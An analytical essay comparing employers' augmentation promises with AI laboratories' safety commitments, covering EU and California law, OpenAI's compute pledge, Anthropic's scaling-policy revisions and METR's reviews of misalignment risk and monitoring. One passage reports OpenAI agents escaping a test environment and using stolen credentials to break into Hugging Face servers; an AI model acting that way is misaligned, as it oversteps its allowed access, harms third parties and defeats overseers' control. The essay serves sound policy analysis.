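A law can protect people who have no union. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants and assessing whether someone deserves credit. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For most systems, the article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so it doesn't require a human in the loop in the strict sense. The main exception is remote identification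 by face or other bodily features, where two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 applies mainly to the company that makes the system. A separate article requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover most of what a reviewer needs, but the law doesn't mention time. A court could still decide that a reviewer with five seconds per case lacks support.

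The act also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed suggest that awareness won't be enough, since instructions and training did not prevent the bias. A regulator could do more by asking for evidence that overseers catch errors, as Ben Green proposed.

None of this applies yet. The requirements were due in August 2026, but a new law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates that law to 24 July. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were still waiting for technical standards on how to comply. That is a reasonable ground for delay, but until the requirements apply, a European worker or patient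 can't use Article 14 to insist on a competent reviewer, and the article won't protect jobs even after that.

### Enforcement, or a machine that isn't good enough

Fox and Shorey's argument implies that augmentation lasts only where someone other than the seller can enforce it. A more pessimistic view, which goes back to Licklider, is that it lasts only until machines are good enough to work alone, and that contracts and laws won't preserve it after that.

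Most of the cases fit both explanations. The support agents had nobody to enforce their role, but their assistant couldn't have done the job without them in 2020. The bus drivers have a strong contract, but a transit agency could not have run its whole network without drivers in 2023 even if the union had allowed it. Separating the two explanations requires a case in which a machine can do the work but people still do it.

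Radiology comes closest to a case where augmentation held. Software now matches doctors at many kinds of scan reading, but doctors still read the scans, in large part because of rules on payment and liability. This counts against the simple form of the pessimistic view. A defender of that view can reply that a machine that does well in tests may still not be good enough for a real hospital, and Moriarity's experience supports this reply. But if "good enough" only means "good enough to have replaced the doctor", no evidence could count against the view.

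Radiology is also a difficult case for Fox and Shorey's side. Hospitals employ more radiologists each year because patients need more scans than the current staff can read, not because a regulator or union requires it. Enforcement can keep a person involved in decisions, but demand has done more to keep people employed. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every scan, but nearly half of the reading disappeared because software could do the second reader's part and the trial's rules allowed it.

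Driverless vehicles may soon provide a cleaner test of whether enforcement protects jobs. Robotaxis already carry paying passengers, and most taxi drivers have no veto over them, whereas the Columbus bus drivers have a contractual veto over driverless buses. If driverless buses become reliable and the bus drivers keep their jobs while taxi drivers lose theirs, enforcement will have made the difference. But the transit agency could offer to buy out the veto, and it would pay more if driverless buses could save more in wages, so even the strongest veto may depend on how good the technology becomes.

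## What the record suggests about AI laboratories' safety commitments

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI laboratory, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, about how it will test, limit or oversee its models. The companies building the most capable models can usually change these promises without anyone else's consent. In Columbus, by contrast, the transit agency can't run a driverless bus unless its drivers' union agrees, though the dangers there are much smaller.

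The history of augmentation promises suggests a reason to distrust laboratories' safety commitments. Companies make both to people who are worried about AI. Both are mostly voluntary, use terms that the company defines, and cost more to keep as the technology improves. An employer saves more by dropping its clerks once software can answer most questions, and a laboratory loses more by pausing once its next model is worth billions. If the comparison holds, safety commitments are likely to last while they cost companies little and weaken as that cost rises.

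The laboratories' safety commitments only partly fit the pattern of companies answering public fears, because the laboratories caused some of those fears themselves. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI far more intelligent than people. Fortune (2024) reports that the company warned such AI might try to kill or enslave humanity, and admitted, "We don't have a solution". IBM's salesmen in the 1950s would probably not have said this about a computer. The commitments were also meant for audiences other than the public. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped its main safety policy would push its own teams to finish safeguards, lead rivals to adopt similar rules and give governments a model for laws.

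### OpenAI's 20 per cent

OpenAI promised the Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, or computing power, is scarce and expensive. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human, then use it to work out how to keep later systems safe.

Less than a year later, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received this allocation. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI dissolved the team that month and said it would spread the work across its research groups.

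The wording of OpenAI's pledge made a breach hard to prove. Suppose the chips it had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, or 400 over four years. The pledge would come to a fifth of that, or 80 units. OpenAI could have delivered 20 a year or all 80 in the final year, so in 2024 nobody could say for certain that it was late.

This pledge also required a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. If total compute grew to 1,000 units a year, the team's 20 units would be only 2 per cent of it. A growing burden therefore doesn't explain the shortfall very well. More likely, other teams wanted the same chips and the safety team had no way to insist on its share. Leike could only ask for the chips or leave, because he couldn't take his employer to arbitration as the bus drivers can.

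### The White House commitments

Also in July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores the companies using public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, each scored at least 60 per cent.

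A low score could mean that a company did very little, or that it did the work and published nothing. The study attributes much of this uncertainty to the commitments themselves. Their wording was often vague, and the White House set up no system to monitor what companies did or report it to the public.

The high scores are somewhat encouraging, but some of the promises were easy to keep. Anthropic (2023) noted that the White House commitments overlapped substantially with precautions it already took for its existing models. OpenAI could therefore score well and still, according to its former staff, fail to deliver the promised compute.

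### Exceptions for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explains how the company tracks AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

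The argument for this clause is that one careful company may achieve little by holding back if a dangerous system is already available. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause and to OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

OpenAI's conditions are better than an unexplained change, and outsiders could at least check whether it had announced the change. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the added risk was small, and small increases can add up. If five laboratories adopted the same clause, each could honestly conclude that its own adjustment added little risk, even if the five adjustments together added a lot.

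### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the easiest commitment to trace from wording to outcome, because the company has published each version. The first, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. Each level required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" or delay releases whenever its models reached a level before the required safeguards were in place.

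Anthropic said it would test a model every time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests would trigger a warning well before the model reached the dangerous level, with a safety margin of about six times the compute. If that happened before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training while it investigated. It would also manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

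The 2023 policy included an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state rushing towards catastrophe, but none for ordinary competition. According to a footnote, other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, but that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic kept an important part of this policy. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it took this precaution without knowing whether its models had definitely reached the threshold. It also says it developed better classifiers because of the policy.

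But Anthropic had made its task easier in the weeks before. In March 2025 it dropped a 2023 promise to define its ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model. It had named some of the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, but had not said what those safeguards would be. In mid-May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger. That is plausible, but Anthropic made the change in the same month the standard took effect.

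Anthropic has been unusually open about smaller lapses. In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short in the policy's first year, including a round of tests finished three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter deadline had encouraged rushed work. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but Anthropic also responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it.

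Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and gave up its general promise to pause. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and described a lack of effective regulation. Its fuller explanation was that its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a study in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

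| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What it said about less careful rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its models got ahead of the required safeguards | Their dangerous models would not excuse its own |
| May 2025 | When a new model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place | It might lower its safeguards, while admitting the risk and urging the government to act |
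| July 2026 | When it had a clear lead in "highly capable" models, or when every rival with such models had strong safeguards and it did not | It made no commitment to delay, but might choose to |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains the May 2025 exception in a footnote, so the company had weakened the 2023 promise before it rewrote the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, requires the company to delay if it is well ahead, when a delay would set it back relatively little, or if all its rivals are safer, when a delay could set it back a lot. The company has made no commitment for a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

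Anthropic argues that if it alone stopped in a race among AI developers, the least careful would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is serious, but it would let every laboratory continue as long as one other did, with each deciding for itself whether its rivals were careless. The disagreement is largely about whether a pause by one leading company would persuade governments or rivals to act, or only remove that company from the race.

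thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had said from the start that it would revise the policy, and its rules let the board do so. In that sense it broke no rule. But people valued the promise because it would apply when pausing was expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels where it expected the requirements to become very hard to meet.

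The evidence fits the idea that safety commitments get more expensive as the technology improves. By Anthropic's account, the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost, but later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement. Anthropic's rewritten safety policy also added duties. The company must now publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, though it calls these goals "nonbinding". It published reports in February and August 2026, and by April it had started the ambitious security research projects on its list.

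### Who directs AI research

Laboratories increasingly use AI to develop AI, so the promise that people stay in charge now applies to their own work. In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Like "Copilot", "intern" is a junior colleague's title, but OpenAI aimed to move AI beyond that junior role 18 months later.

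Google DeepMind gave a more reassuring description of its research in October 2026. According to Decrypt, it reported that AI wrote most of its production code, that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that it had seen no significant acceleration in its overall progress. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the gains came too recently for DeepMind's measure to show them.

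The 88 per cent figure doesn't show how much people decided. "Steer or contribute" could mean designing the change or typing a sentence of instructions, and programmers approve nearly all of an AI agent's requests for permission. The figure also describes what the software needed in the autumn of 2026. DeepMind did not promise to keep the share at that level, so a fall to 40 per cent would break no commitment.

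Anthropic treats automated research as a danger that calls for stronger safeguards, but it has changed when those safeguards apply. Its 2025 policy set one threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model had not reached this level, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the rewritten policy left that threshold out.

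The current threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal rate for reasons that probably include automation. The 2025 policy had a lower threshold, for AI that could do a junior researcher's job, and a higher one, for dramatic acceleration. The lower threshold mainly required Anthropic to explain in writing how it was limiting the risk from models with goals of their own, which it now does in its regular risk reports. The company therefore still does much of the work that the lower threshold would have required, but it no longer has to announce that AI can do a junior researcher's job.

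In July 2026 Anthropic clarified what counts as double the normal rate of progress. If progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI, and AI brings it back to normal, then AI is responsible for half the progress but the threshold has not been crossed. The definition makes sense for Anthropic's stated aim of detecting runaway acceleration, but it doesn't measure how much of the research people still direct.

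Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. No human team could read that much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of whether its models are dangerous. The review may catch mistakes, but readers who distrust Claude have little reason to trust its review.

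### What METR could see

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these assessments. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from their company's models to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic published METR's review alongside it. METR was blunter about Anthropic's February 2026 report. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

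Anthropic's August risk report covered models in use on 15 July and rated the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, as low. METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The METR researchers thought the rating was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Withheld examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

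If the risk is low because models have limited abilities, it will rise as they improve unless safeguards improve too. Many jobs have likewise been safe only until machines could do the work.

For that review, METR's researchers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR's access then grew. In September Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, and in mid-October six METR staff began using Anthropic's internal systems with almost the same access as its own risk team. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic also gave them computers and workspace, and cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

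The evaluators had better access for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. They agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy's definition also refers to double the normal rate, but its baseline is earlier, from before AI contributed much to the research.

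The public can't check these conclusions and has to rely on METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers advance faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR lists what it could and couldn't discuss.

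Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and its ties are too close for real independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building with some of them.

The critical reviews are evidence that these ties have not silenced METR. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous but can't stop Anthropic from releasing it. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

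### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) sets out both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

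Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

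Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared. An employee who sincerely cares about safety can still break a reasonable confidentiality rule, and a company can use such a rule to get rid of a critic. Either way, the dismissals may have made other employees more cautious. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. If staff are less open with an evaluator, the evaluator learns less even if the company keeps its promise of access.

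### What the laws make enforceable

Safety commitments are less voluntary than they were in 2023. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The full requirements apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

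SB 53 makes a company's published framework enforceable. But the company writes the framework and chooses its thresholds, and the law doesn't set a point at which anyone must pause. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the document that SB 53 requires. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separating them is a sensible way to handle overlapping laws, but it means a company's most ambitious promises may be the hardest to enforce. California does forbid materially misleading statements about how a developer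 manages catastrophic risk, so a false claim about a voluntary policy could still break the law.

The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to public authorities or to the right people within the company. It may not protect someone who talks to a private evaluator such as METR.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains these duties, but the duties also bind companies that don't sign. Following the code is one way to show that they comply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to impose it in August 2026. A company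 with revenue of $10 billion would risk a fine of up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

The voluntary policies helped bring about these laws. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore had some of its intended effect, even though the company later dropped the policy's central promise.

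### Where the analogy fails

The laboratories' safety commitments differ from the promise of augmentation mainly in how much the laboratories wrote down. IBM has never had to withdraw its principle that AI should augment human intelligence, because almost nothing would count as breaking it. Anthropic's promise to pause was specific enough that the company had to rewrite it in public, and anyone can compare the versions. It would be unfair to treat Anthropic as less trustworthy than companies that never promised anything definite, and critics who do so will teach laboratories to make vaguer promises.

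AI laboratories also differ from the employers who promised augmentation in their use of outside evaluation. No such employer is known to have given outsiders almost the same access to its staffing plans as its own managers and then let them publish their conclusions. Laboratories have also warned about their own products, though such warnings can also impress investors.

In one respect, the analogy understates the problem with the laboratories' safety commitments, because they are harder to check than promises about jobs. Economists can count the clerks still employed a year after a computer arrives, but a year without a catastrophe shows little about whether a laboratory's safeguards work. The models may not have been capable enough to cause one, as METR's researchers suspected of the July 2026 models. A failure of the safeguards could also harm people everywhere, including those who never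 heard the laboratory's promise.

The comparison therefore gives good reason to expect laboratories to weaken their commitments when they become burdensome, but it is poor evidence that they never meant them. Anthropic could have been sincere both when it activated safeguards it was unsure were required and when it later withdrew its general promise to pause, thinking that later safeguards might be impossible.

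### Questions to ask of a commitment

These cases suggest asking who defines a commitment's terms, since Anthropic could revise what "double the normal rate" meant. They also suggest asking who checks compliance, since the White House appointed nobody to do so, and what happens when a company breaks its promise, since OpenAI's safety team could do little except resign when it did not get the compute it was promised. Someone has to be able to change a commitment, because a rule written in 2023 may be wrong for the models of 2026, but it matters a great deal who that is.

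| Commitment | Who defines its terms | Who checks it | What breaking it costs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 per cent of compute | OpenAI | Nobody outside | Criticism and resignations | OpenAI |
| White House commitments | The companies and the White House, often vaguely | Independent researchers, from public information | Criticism | Each company, in practice |
| Anthropic's conditions for delay | Anthropic | Its staff and outside reviewers | Criticism and perhaps resignations | Its board, after consulting a trust |
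| Frameworks under SB 53 | The company, within the law's requirements | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million a violation | The company, if it publishes its reasons |
| The Columbus bus drivers' veto | The agency and the union | The union | An arbitrator's ruling | The agency and the union together |

The power to change a commitment probably matters most. A company that can withdraw a promise before it becomes a burden never has to break it, so strict definitions and good inspectors add little protection. The Columbus agency can't withdraw its promise while its contract lasts.

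A laboratory could bind itself in a similar way by requiring an outside body's consent, or a year's notice, before it weakens a commitment. Anthropic has moved slightly in this direction. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it approves the reviewers. But the board only has to consult the trust when it wants to change the policy itself.
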